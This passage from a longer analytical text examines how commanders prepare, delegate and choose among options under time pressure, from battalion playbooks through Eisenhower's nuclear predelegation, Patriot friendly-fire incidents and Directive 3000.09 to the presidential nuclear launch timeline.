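2. Twenty-five minutes to study the enemy and ground and form a tentative plan
3. Twenty minutes to complete it with the other leaders
4. Ten minutes to give the order

In Perez's example, the commander announces the likely formation in the first five minutes, before studying the enemy, so that the platoons can start rehearsing it. This gives the formation a long head start over any alternative. The commander says only that he anticipates using it, which leaves room for a change if the map shows that two platoons can't advance side by side.

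Garlick and Devine took their proposal for one-word battalion plays, published in December 2025, from American football. The Indianapolis Colts often skipped the huddle, the meeting in which players agree on the next play, so that their quarterback, Peyton Manning, could study the defence and then choose. Chip Kelly's team at Oregon went faster by signalling plays from the sideline on poster boards. Garlick and Devine prefer Oregon's method for battalions with no time to plan. That method also moves the choice of play from the quarterback to the sideline.

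Most of the work takes place at the home base. A working group from every part of the staff writes a card for each play, covering reconnaissance, artillery, protection and supply as well as movement. Garlick and Devine want at least seven plays: a quick attack around the left, a quick attack around the right, a frontal attack, an advance to find the enemy, a quick breach of an obstacle, the defence of a line such as a river, and a mobile defence. Leaders down to platoon level learn the cards, and companies rehearse them together. Two companies might attack the third several times in a day and swap sides the next day.

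Suppose a battalion then gets five hours' notice to defend a river it has never seen. The commander calls "Anvil", an invented code word for defending a river line. The platoon leaders know at once which company goes on the left, which on the right and which waits in reserve, and they start loading. The staff still have to send out new boundaries, limits on artillery fire and triggers for using the reserve, because the code word doesn't specify where the river bends or which company should cover the ford. Garlick and Devine insist on this, and describe each card as a template, not the correct way to fight. If the adaptation takes one hour and a full plan would have taken three, the companies gain two hours.

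Pitts, writing eight months earlier, doubted that drills could replace much planning above company level. A platoon fights largely through a series of drills, and its leader chooses which to use and where. A battalion's order has to coordinate several companies on a particular piece of ground with each other, neighbouring units and the brigade's artillery. Pitts describes a rehearsal for a night attack on a town in which four companies were to use the same road. When one company commander asked who would go first, the senior officers realised they hadn't decided. They settled it hastily and left, and the four company commanders stayed behind and divided the objective among themselves. The battalion's leaders didn't hear about these changes, though they still had formal authority over the plan.

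Both positions require the staff to fit the plan to the ground, but they differ on how long that takes. Garlick and Devine report no trial of a battalion playbook that would settle the question. A battalion could test it by calling a play on unfamiliar terrain and timing how long its companies take to agree on boundaries and an order of march. It would have to repeat the test often, because new platoon leaders may not know what a call such as "Anvil" means. Garlick and Devine write that battalions peak every two years after a major exercise, then lose so many people that they have to start again.

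### How the author of a menu shapes the choice

A commander who calls "Anvil" chooses freely, but only from a list that somebody else wrote. Garlick and Devine's seven basic plays don't include a withdrawal or a delaying action, in which a unit gives up ground slowly to gain time. A battalion could add both. If it doesn't, a commander with only minutes to decide can order a frontal attack with one word but needs a whole new plan to pull back, so she may attack because the attack is already planned.

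Staff who draw up a list of options can also steer the choice without leaving any option out. For example, they may favour the northern crossing, while the commander would prefer the southern one if she saw a serious plan for it. If they offer a good plan for the north and a careless one for the south, she will pick the north, even if every statement in the briefing is true.

Scoring the options may hide the same influence. Brender recommends comparing courses of action by how far each reduces the main risks, with risks to the mission counting for more than risks to the force. The planner decides how much more. Suppose the northern plan reduces the risk to the mission by 60 points and the risk to the force by 20, while the southern plan reduces them by 40 and 55. The southern plan scores higher if mission risk counts one and a half times as much as force risk, but the northern plan scores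 higher if it counts twice as much.

| Weight on mission risk | North | South | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times force risk | 110 | 115 | South |
| 2 times force risk | 140 | 135 | North |

Both weights follow Brender's rule, but the winning plan changes at a weight of 1.75, so whoever picks the weight can pick the plan. The commander should set the weight before anyone calculates the scores, because afterwards she and her staff will find it hard to forget which weight makes which plan win.

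Brender also offers a method for producing distinct options. For each serious risk, planners list more than one way to counter it. For example, they might suppress enemy air defences with artillery or distract them with a deception. Each answer can become the core of a separate plan. Rejected plans can then serve as branches or as a believable deception because, unlike throwaway options, they could have worked. But a rejected plan remains available only while units can still switch to it, so the commander has to keep the forces it needs within reach.

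### What to settle while there is still time

Before she puts a prepared option aside, the commander should settle five things. For the captain at the bridge, her answers might fit on one card:

| To settle | Entry on the card |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Our battalion will be back across the river by 20:00. Tanks cannot use the eastern track. |
| Trigger | Destroy the bridge when at least ten enemy tanks reach the ridge *and* the battalion has reported its last vehicle across. |
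| Real alternative | A tank company at the road junction can block the near bank. It needs 20 minutes' notice. |
| Doing nothing | The enemy can cross ten minutes after reaching the ridge. The bridge stays usable for tomorrow's counterattack. |
| Expiry | This order lapses at 06:00. After that, keep the charges ready and ask before firing. |

Assumptions need to be specific enough for a scout to disprove. Pitts complains that intelligence officers present the enemy's plan as though they had read his orders, and recommends marking what they know and what they are guessing in different colours. Each guess is a possible branch. For example, if the staff is guessing that tanks can't use a track, it can decide in advance how to respond if they do.

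The alternative needs its own people, place and notice time, or it can't be carried out. The card also shows that it is the first option to become unavailable. The tank company needs 20 minutes, but the enemy is ten minutes from the bridge once he reaches the ridge. To keep this option, the commander needs an earlier decision point, when the enemy is still at least 20 minutes from the bridge.

Staffs easily omit doing nothing from the list of options because nobody has to plan it. But it is what will happen if the commander hesitates or nobody can reach her, so she should know its likely consequences. These may be better than she expects. If the tanks on the ridge are a feint, a captain who waits still has a usable bridge. If the staff doesn't describe the consequences of doing nothing, an officer who recommends action can compare that action with an imagined disaster.

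An expiry date makes somebody review the option. The sooner its assumptions are likely to fail, the sooner it should expire. Suppose an option rests on four assumptions, each with an independent 5% chance of failing on any given day. The chance that all four still hold is 81% after one day, 66% after two and 54% after three. A commander who wants to be at least 80% sure that all four hold has to renew the option daily. The card must also include instructions for the captain on what to do once the order lapses, because otherwise he may fire the charges on an expired order or assume that he should remove them.

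### How a stale option shows itself

A prepared option can go out of date even if its text hasn't changed. The clearest sign is an assumption that has proved false, so Harrell wants a staff cell to keep checking the assumptions. The Marines check their assumptions in the last two hours before a mission begins.

The timings can become wrong even when every assumption holds. If Alpha company has moved since the staff drew its trigger line and now needs 75 minutes to reach the southern position, the line should be 18 kilometres out instead of 12, but nothing in the written branch will show the error. A staff can catch this by recalculating the times whenever a unit named in an option changes its position, strength or equipment.

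People's behaviour gives other clues. Pitts finds that late at night in a war game, staff officers start answering "no change" to every question, and the planner gratefully writes it down. Pitts recommends asking whether they are sure and naming something they might have missed. An officer who has checked will be able to cite a report or a time. It is also a bad sign if nobody can explain why a trigger is where it is, or if everyone who rehearsed the option has left the unit.

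Planners are often poor judges of whether their own plan still works. Harrell recommends that one team hand its plan to another face to face, because newcomers ask questions that the original planners no longer think of after days on the same problem. This can take as little as fifteen minutes, but planners often just drop the files into a shared folder. A commander could test an older option the same way, by giving the card to an officer who had no part in writing it and asking him to start carrying it out on today's map. If he soon has to telephone the person who wrote it, the option needs more work, and the commander should take it off her list until that work is done, so that the list doesn't overstate her choices.

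## Delegating a decision before the event

A prepared option is useless if the only person authorized to choose it is dead, out of contact or too slow. A commander who foresees this can delegate the choice in advance. She then has to condense the guidance she would have given during the event into a few sentences, for someone who may not be able to ask her what she meant.

The captain at the bridge had a one-line predelegation: "If the enemy threatens the bridge and you cannot reach me, use your judgement." A complete delegation has six parts, and the commander left out most of them.

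| Part | What the one-line order leaves open | A fuller order |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Who decides if the captain is hurt | The captain, or failing him the senior engineer at the bridge |
| Trigger | What counts as a threat, and how hard he must try to reach her | Enemy tanks on the ridge, and no answer on two radio channels for three minutes |
| Permission | Which actions "judgement" covers | He may destroy the bridge or leave it standing |
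| Limits | What he must not do | He may not fire the charges while anyone is on the bridge |
| Duty to report | Whether she ever hears about it | He sends a runner at once to say what he did and why |
| End | When his authority lapses | When she answers the radio, or at 06:00 |

The trigger has two conditions. The tanks must reach the ridge, and the subordinate must have called the commander for three minutes without an answer. Those calls take up three of the ten minutes he has once the tanks reach the ridge. If the commander drops the second condition, he can act sooner, but he may then decide alone when he could have reached her by radio.

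Strict limits in one part of a delegation can make up for loose wording in another. A vague trigger does little harm if the captain may only close the road, but the trigger must be worded exactly if he may take an action that strands a battalion.

### Eisenhower's instructions

In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower wanted U.S. forces to be able to answer a Soviet attack that killed him or cut him off. *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces his approvals through records that its publisher, the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, persuaded the government to declassify. Eisenhower approved rules for air defence in 1956, general guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions to senior commanders in late 1959. He wrote parts of the instructions himself.

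The recipients of Eisenhower's instructions included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of the European and Atlantic commands. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions and to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. He thought giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He also didn't want the recipients to delegate the authority further, for example to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

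Under the main trigger, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a commander could act "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or his successor. This covers two situations, which a draft of February 1957 lists separately. As Wellerstein (2020) summarises them in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, either the commander cannot get a decision from the president or he judges that there is no time for one. In the second situation, the president may be alive and reachable by telephone, but the commander has real authority because he decides that asking would take too long.

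There also had to be an attack, and Burr lists the kinds that counted: missiles from a submarine, an air attack on a major U.S. force, a major assault in an area abroad that such a force occupied, or a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The attack on forces abroad did not have to be nuclear, so if Warsaw Pact armies had overrun the Americans in West Germany with ordinary tanks and artillery, the general in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

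Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the admiral holding that command could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communication was impossible. He had to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and be ready to use them.

The value of that evidence depends on how many channels he has. In an invented example, on a tense day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, which would cut every channel, and a 1 in 100 chance that any given channel fails for some other reason. If he has one channel and it goes dead, the probability that an attack is the cause is about 9%. If he has two channels that fail independently and both go dead, it is 91%, and with three it is 99.9%. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a power failure or solar storm knocks out all the channels together, the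 probability never rises much above 50%, however many he adds.

Eisenhower insisted that, in addition to silence, it be "very clear" that the commander knew a nuclear attack had occurred, and the order to the Strategic Air Command called for confirmation by procedures the president had approved. These orders to individual commanders have been released only with many deletions, and Burr thinks later versions may have superseded them.

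What a commander could do depended on where the weapons would explode. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, summarised the rules in September 1964, and the National Security Archive later published his memorandum:

| Situation | What a commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers approach, or a submarine is about to fire at the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, without consulting the president |
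| Soviet forces attack U.S. forces overseas and the commander cannot reach the president, or must act at once to avert a catastrophic defeat | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States and the president is out of reach | The head of the Strategic Air Command orders an attack on Soviet territory |

The authority that was easiest to trigger was therefore also the most limited. Eisenhower considered a nuclear explosion far from any city "a very much less serious matter" than one on land.

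For attacks on U.S. territory or forces, a commander first had to "make every effort" to consult the president, so far as this was "consistent with the preservation of his command". That qualification weakens the requirement considerably, because a general who believes that missiles will destroy his bombers in ten minutes can reasonably conclude that he has no time to keep telephoning. The more vulnerable his forces are, the sooner he may stop trying.

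The February 1957 draft also ruled out using nuclear weapons in response to a minor attack, or an attack on minor U.S. forces, and limited their size and number to what was necessary. A limit on scale helps only if the commander has a small option available. From 1960, the U.S. nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, assumed massive use in the first attack, so a commander who wanted to retaliate with restraint would have had to improvise.

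Under the same draft, he had to report any use to the president immediately, and his authority ended as soon as he could communicate with the president or a successor. The Atlantic commander had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

### What later presidents changed

Eisenhower's predelegation instructions changed very little for several years. In January 1961 Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy let the instructions stand, so they were in force during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. By January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. McNamara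 nevertheless recommended updated instructions in March 1964, and Johnson approved a text that was "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

A plan called Furtherance is the clearest example of an old plan that nobody had rethought. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by Feaver and Geers, reports that if the president was dead or missing, the plan provided in some circumstances for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. China could therefore have been destroyed in a war that Moscow had started. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers proposed giving commanders the option of responding against only one of the two countries, and having them answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

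In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these arrangements. Research by the analyst Bruce Blair indicates that predelegation continued in some form until at least the late 1980s. Whether any of it survives today is secret.

### Surviving a strike on the leaders

Feaver and Geers think the case for predelegation is strongest when compared with the alternatives. Under the law of succession, power passes from the president down a list that starts with the vice president and the speaker of the House. An attack on Washington might kill most of these people at once, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. The military chain of command could take over automatically instead, but the legal basis for this would be weak, and as officials lost and regained contact, several might believe they were in charge. With predelegation, the president keeps the legal authority,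 makes the permission as narrow as he likes, and takes control back when he can. It also costs almost nothing, whereas a communications network that could survive every kind of attack might be impossible to build.

Predelegation may also deter an attack. An enemy has a reason to kill a few people in Washington if that would prevent retaliation, but he has much less to gain if seven commanders scattered around the world could still retaliate.

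Instructions that delegate a nuclear decision in advance can deter an enemy only if he knows about them, but Eisenhower kept his secret. Too much detail would help an enemy work out how to defeat the arrangement, so a government has to decide how much to reveal. As a compromise, Britain makes it public that its instructions exist but keeps their contents secret. Each prime minister writes a letter telling submarine commanders what to do after a nuclear war, and it stays in a safe on board.

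### Accident, misjudgement and secrecy

Feaver and Geers describe an "always-never dilemma" in which leaders want nuclear weapons to work always when ordered and never otherwise. Delegating authority to more commanders makes it more likely that one survives to order a response, but also that one uses the authority wrongly. Suppose each commander has a 50% chance of surviving an attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wrongly using his authority. The chance that at least one survives is 87.5% with three commanders and 99.2% with seven. Over the 17 years from 1959 to 1976, the chance of at least one wrongful use is 5% with three commanders and 11% with seven. Nobody knows the real figures, so a president deciding how many commanders to authorize has to guess.

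Technical locks can't remove this risk. The arrangement is meant for when nobody in Washington can send a code, so the commander must already have everything he needs to give a valid order. This also lets him make an unauthorised order look authorised to the people below him. The safeguards are his integrity and his agreement with the president about what the instructions mean.

That agreement was not certain. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command until 1957, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground, although Eisenhower's instructions required an actual attack first. Officers may also feel pressure to use their weapons before they lose them, while a president might accept the loss to keep the war from spreading.

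Eisenhower shared some of these worries. He told officials in June 1958 that war is a political act and that they should expect civil authorities to seek control. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their territory or expel U.S. forces. The allies would have had reason to object, since a general could have started a nuclear war on their soil without asking them.

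American voters did not know either. During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke about predelegation, and Johnson denied that such authority existed. On 22 September, Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. Scholars first mentioned the instructions in print in the early 1980s, and the government released the first documents in 1998. Secrecy kept enemies from studying the triggers, but it also meant that almost nobody outside the system could point out a badly defined trigger.

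### A wargame about vulnerable command networks

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. The teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen possible actions and explaining their aims.

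The researchers varied only the cyber situation. Some teams learned that the enemy could probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that they could do this to the enemy, some learned both, and some learned neither.

Many of the teams with a vulnerable network responded by giving launch authority to lower commanders or by automating the launch. Schneider and colleagues give examples but no percentage, so it is hard to tell how common this choice was. One team planned to free part of its arsenal from the network by "delegating authority to lower level commanders to mount a nuclear retaliation". The trigger was either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the network. Another team wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

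Both triggers have serious flaws. A lower commander whose line goes dead cannot easily tell a cyberattack from a broken cable, and a submarine captain is poorly placed to judge whether his country has lost a war. The other results make the first trigger look worse. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that could attack the enemy's network but were not vulnerable themselves chose to attack, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. Some players thought this would escalate the conflict less than other options. If one government attacks a network for that reason, and the other has ordered its officers to answer such an attack with nuclear weapons, they can start a nuclear war that neither intended.

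Fear of the vulnerability did not make teams strike first. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% of teams did, and all of those teams could attack the enemy's network. About half or more of the players on teams that were vulnerable but could not attack the enemy's network said the weakness had made them more cautious with nuclear weapons.

The researchers deliberately gave players an extreme vulnerability, which a real network with backups would probably not have. There was no opponent to react, and only 16% of players described themselves as nuclear experts. So the game is better evidence that predelegation appeals to people in this position than of how often it would lead to disaster. Schneider and colleagues instead recommend building networks with fewer central hubs and more separate routes. A president with several independent routes has less need to delegate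 the decision. In later work, Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

### Air defence and automatic fire

Air-defence crews may have a minute or less to decide, so their commanders delegate routinely. Western forces use three standard settings, called weapons control statuses:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
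- **Weapons tight:** fire only at aircraft positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

Suppose a radar shows ten aircraft, of which the crew has identified four as friendly and one as hostile. Under weapons hold, the crew may fire at none of them unless one attacks. Under weapons tight, it may fire at the hostile one, and under weapons free, at the six not identified as friendly. The commander can change the setting for a whole region with a single message, so this delegation is unusually easy to adjust. But under any setting, a crew that believes a missile is coming at it may still fire in self-defence.

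In the semi-automatic mode of the Patriot, a U.S. Army missile system, an operator has to order each launch. In automatic mode, the system follows a pre-approved plan, firing at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the electronic challenge used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and lacked a full picture of the airspace because some communications equipment had not arrived. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

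On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The Patriot software had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. By later accounts, an officer told a battery to make its launchers ready but did not order it to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

People made the final decision about the Tornado, but they had little information beyond a symbol on a screen, so much of the real authority lay with whoever had written the classification criteria. A British board of inquiry later found those criteria too broad for the missiles Iraq might have used.

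Friendly flights also far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. An automatic mode that suits a heavy missile attack can be a bad choice when most of the traffic is friendly, so someone has to be responsible for switching it off when the threat changes.

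Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as structured airspace or the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground. Ramos led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that machines should help with such decisions but not make them, because they cannot judge what people intend. The point about ground combat is persuasive, but the Patriot errors happened in airspace that the coalition controlled. Uncluttered airspace makes it easier for a machine to detect an object, but helps much less with identifying whose it is.

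### Directive 3000.09

The main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. Lawfare and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* both explain that the policy neither bans these weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", contrary to common belief. It does require senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before fielding.

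The military can skip the senior review for a system that defends an occupied base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An operator has to supervise the system, and it may select only objects such as missiles and aircraft, not people. It still needs testing and a legal review. The 2023 version extended the exception to the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

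The department accepts delegation to a machine if the permission is narrow and defensive. Eisenhower's reasoning about bombers over the ocean was similar. The weak point of the department's approach is the supervising operator, who is there to correct the machine but has the least time to do so in the attacks that the exception covers.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the policy to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the senior review as a current requirement.

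Wood and Hamilton also identify a problem with approving a weapon in advance. Engineers may retrain its software on new battlefield data, and even small changes can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Testing one version can take longer than producing the next. An officer who approves a weapon in March may therefore be relying on a different one in June. Eisenhower did not have this problem, because he knew which generals he had chosen to trust. Wood and Hamilton would place legal and operational advisers inside the companies so that checking runs alongside development. This could catch problems earlier, though somebody would still have to decide which updates are large enough to need a new approval.

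### Cyber defence

Feaver and Geers wrote their history of nuclear predelegation to draw lessons for defending computer networks. They find that in both fields, attacks can arrive very fast and often use methods nobody has seen before, and few political leaders understand the technology. A cyberattack may do its damage before even a local commander has gathered the evidence, so it may be more useful to delegate to software that responds automatically.

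The comparison is weaker in two respects. A ballistic missile's origin is clear, but a cyberattacker can hide by routing an attack through other people's computers in several countries. A cyberattack is also very unlikely to do as much harm as a nuclear war, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of giving up control. Feaver and Geers (2017) concluded that any predelegation should be mainly defensive.

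Defenders can block hostile traffic without knowing who sent it, but they need to know who sent it to retaliate. In 2008 someone got malicious code into U.S. Central Command's networks, including classified ones, through a flash drive. The Pentagon never established with certainty who was responsible, but it could still remove the code and ban flash drives worldwide.

The threshold for responding to a possible attack is F/(F + M), where F is the harm done by responding to a false alarm and M is the harm done by missing a real attack. This threshold is much lower for mild responses than for drastic ones. Suppose M is 50 units. If blocking an innocent address for an hour does 1 unit of harm, software should block when the chance of an attack is above about 2%. If shutting down a foreign computer might also disable a hospital, and F is 200, the defender should be at least 80% sure. The two responses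 need different triggers, so a sensible delegation would let software block traffic on slight evidence and leave the shutdown to a person.

Feaver and Geers would allow action against a foreign computer without prior approval only in a few cases, such as when the other country will not help, or when there is no time to ask before the attack does irreparable harm. Even then, they would start with the mildest method that works, such as ending the malicious process and leaving the rest of the machine running. They also suggest a duty to report, which Eisenhower's commanders never had. During the operation, the military could tell the computer's administrator and that country's police what it is doing and why.

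## Choosing among prepared options within minutes: the nuclear launch decision

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reports that the last formal permission of the kind Eisenhower gave his commanders appears to have ended in 1992. Only the president can now order a nuclear launch, and no law requires him to consult anyone first. But if missiles were on their way, he would have a few minutes to choose from options that other people wrote, after a briefing from an officer who knows those options far better than he does.

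### Where the thirty minutes go

A Russian land-based missile would reach the United States in just under 30 minutes (Brown and Lewis, *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*). One fired from a submarine near the coast could take 15 minutes (Blair 2018, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*).

Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to early-warning crews in Colorado and Nebraska, who judge whether the country is under attack. If they think it is, officers start a conference call and add more senior people until they reach the president, who may be on his way to a bunker. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs him on his options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase known as the "football". Once the president chooses, he reads a code from a card called the "biscuit" to prove who he is. The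 Pentagon's command centre turns his choice into a coded message, and the launch crews check it and turn their keys, after which nobody can recall the missiles.

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost immediate | Knight-Boyle |
| Crews make a first assessment | Within 3 minutes of the first reports | Blair |
| Ground radars pick up the missiles | About 10 minutes after launch | Knight-Boyle |
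| Officers assemble the conference | Varies with the urgency | Knight-Boyle |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | As little as 30 seconds | Blair |
| The president decides | 6 minutes or less | Blair |
| The president proves his identity | A few seconds | Blair |
| The command centre sends the order | 1 to 2 minutes | Knight-Boyle, Blair |
| Crews fire the first silo missiles | 1 to 2 minutes | Blair, Knight-Boyle |

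The president faces a deadline because the United States keeps up to 400 missiles in silos whose locations an attacker knows, and they must launch before they are hit. Blair estimates that crews could launch them all within five minutes of the president's order. If the attack comes from land-based missiles, the president must therefore decide by about minute 25. If everyone waits for the radar data at minute 10, they have 15 minutes to check it, find the president, gather his advisers, brief him and let him think.

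If a nearby submarine launched missiles, the president would have to decide by about minute 10. The first assessment would take three minutes and the briefing half a minute, leaving him six and a half minutes if somebody reached him instantly. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes "to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

Other estimates of the president's thinking time vary widely. Jeffrey Lewis gives him two or three minutes at best. Blair allowed up to ten in The Japan Times' *Nuclear strategists call for bold move* (2017), and Brown and Lewis quote a figure of at most twelve. Much of the difference probably comes from how much time each estimate first subtracts for assessment and briefing.

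Officers can give the president more time to decide by calling him sooner, but then they have less to tell him. Blair reports that Strategic Command now tries to start the procedure before anyone has confirmed an attack, and sometimes before a missile has left the ground. As a result, presidents have several times heard about ambiguous threats that turned out to be nothing, whereas even the worst false alarms of the Cold War never reached the president.

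The president may also have no one to consult except the head of Strategic Command. In exercises, and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* warns that concentrating launch power in one person gives "enormous and irrevocable influence" to that person's main source of information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the president is a superior with a very low chance of being informed (E), and the commander is a subordinate with a very high one (e).

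### What the planners had already settled

Harry Truman had more time than this, but others had made most of the decision to use the atomic bomb before he took office. In April 1945, less than two weeks into his presidency, he read a memorandum by General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project. Groves assumed that the United States would use the bomb and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". The first members of the air unit that would drop it were about to leave for their overseas base. In July Groves drafted the order to attack, and the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved it. Knight-Boyle points out that Truman could still have stopped the bombing and chose not to.

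After Nagasaki, Truman learned that the military planned to drop a third atomic bomb on 19 August, and he told its leaders to use no more without his explicit approval. The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike grew out of that instruction.

It gave later presidents little say over the plans. In 1960 the military produced its first integrated war plan, the SIOP, and in September 1961 it briefed John F. Kennedy on the plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of that briefing, describes a plan for the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces in the initial attack on "the Sino-Soviet Bloc". The planners had thus already decided to treat the Soviet Union and China as a single enemy and to judge the plan by how well it used the available weapons. Kennedy could approve or refuse the attack, but had little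 hope of getting a much smaller one during a war.

In July 1961, McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that the nuclear war plan was "dangerously rigid" and might leave him very little choice. Twelve years later, Richard Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger was still complaining that it was "the height of immorality" to have killing 80 million people as the only option.

In *A Sobering Duty* (2025), Kos and Gibbons studied every administration from Truman's to Biden's and found that presidents were generally horrified by the plans for total nuclear war. Several asked for smaller options, but entrenched interests and bureaucratic procedures hindered them. In 1974 the Pentagon told the military to develop a range of attacks from limited to major. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) suggests that developing smaller options took so long partly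 because the officers who prepared the SIOP worked without civilian scrutiny. Presidents could issue guidance but had no good way to check whether the targets matched it.

The options also became easier to read. Under Kennedy they came with coloured cartoons, so an aide could quickly explain how many millions would die in each attack. Jimmy Carter complained that the document was too dense for a fast decision, and staff reduced it to a simple list. A later aide compared it to a Denny's breakfast menu. A short list helps a president who has six minutes to decide, but someone has to choose what to leave out.

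The SIOP gave way to a "family of plans" in 2003. Each new president either keeps his predecessor's guidance or issues his own. Knight-Boyle describes how the Pentagon turns this guidance, a few pages of aims, into targets and matches each with a weapon. Lawyers review the results. Strategic Command keeps the options up to date, for example by removing Russian silos that no longer exist. A president who faces an attack in his first week would therefore choose from options built on an earlier president's aims.

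The president may reject all the prepared options and ask for a new one. Strategic Command can plan a small strike fairly quickly, but Blair estimates that a new option would take hours to days, which is too long when missiles are already in the air. A president who wants a different option available during an attack has to ask for it months earlier, when he issues his guidance.

### Does the process lean toward launch?

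General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces in the early 1990s, said that the people who ran the nuclear system never accepted the official policy that the United States could absorb a first attack and then respond. He said they built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead landed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, called this "jamming" the president. Everyone below the president follows a checklist and expects him to say yes. Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still worked this way, although Barack Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launching on warning.

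Officials reply that a president can always wait or decline. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) interviewed 33 current and former officials and other experts for *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by Congress. They reject the idea that the process moves automatically from warning to launch. In their account, the president and his advisers can go back and forth between assessing the situation and revising the options, and a launch is possible but not the default. The scripts for the conference calls have also become more conversational and "less interrogative".

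Three protections are meant to guard against a false alarm. Analysts consider whether an attack makes sense given the international situation, two kinds of sensor (such as infrared satellites and radar) must both detect it, and a conference then reviews the evidence. In 1979 somebody loaded a test scenario into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty chip produced a false warning of an attack. Officers caught both errors before the president had to decide whether to launch.

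The two sides are partly talking about different things. Officials describe the president's formal authority, meaning what he is free to do. Butler described what the people around the president have rehearsed and expect, which affects how much real authority he has. Butler ran the system, but that was more than thirty years ago. The account by Chambers and colleagues is more recent, but it relies on unattributed interviews, and outsiders can't read the scripts.

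A quick launch would mainly save the president's own silo missiles from destruction. It would not stop the missiles already on their way, and the submarines at sea could retaliate days later without the silo missiles. In the threshold F/(F + M), M is therefore only the harm of losing those silo missiles, while F is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If F is 1,000 times M, the president should launch only if he is more than 99.9% sure that the attack is real.

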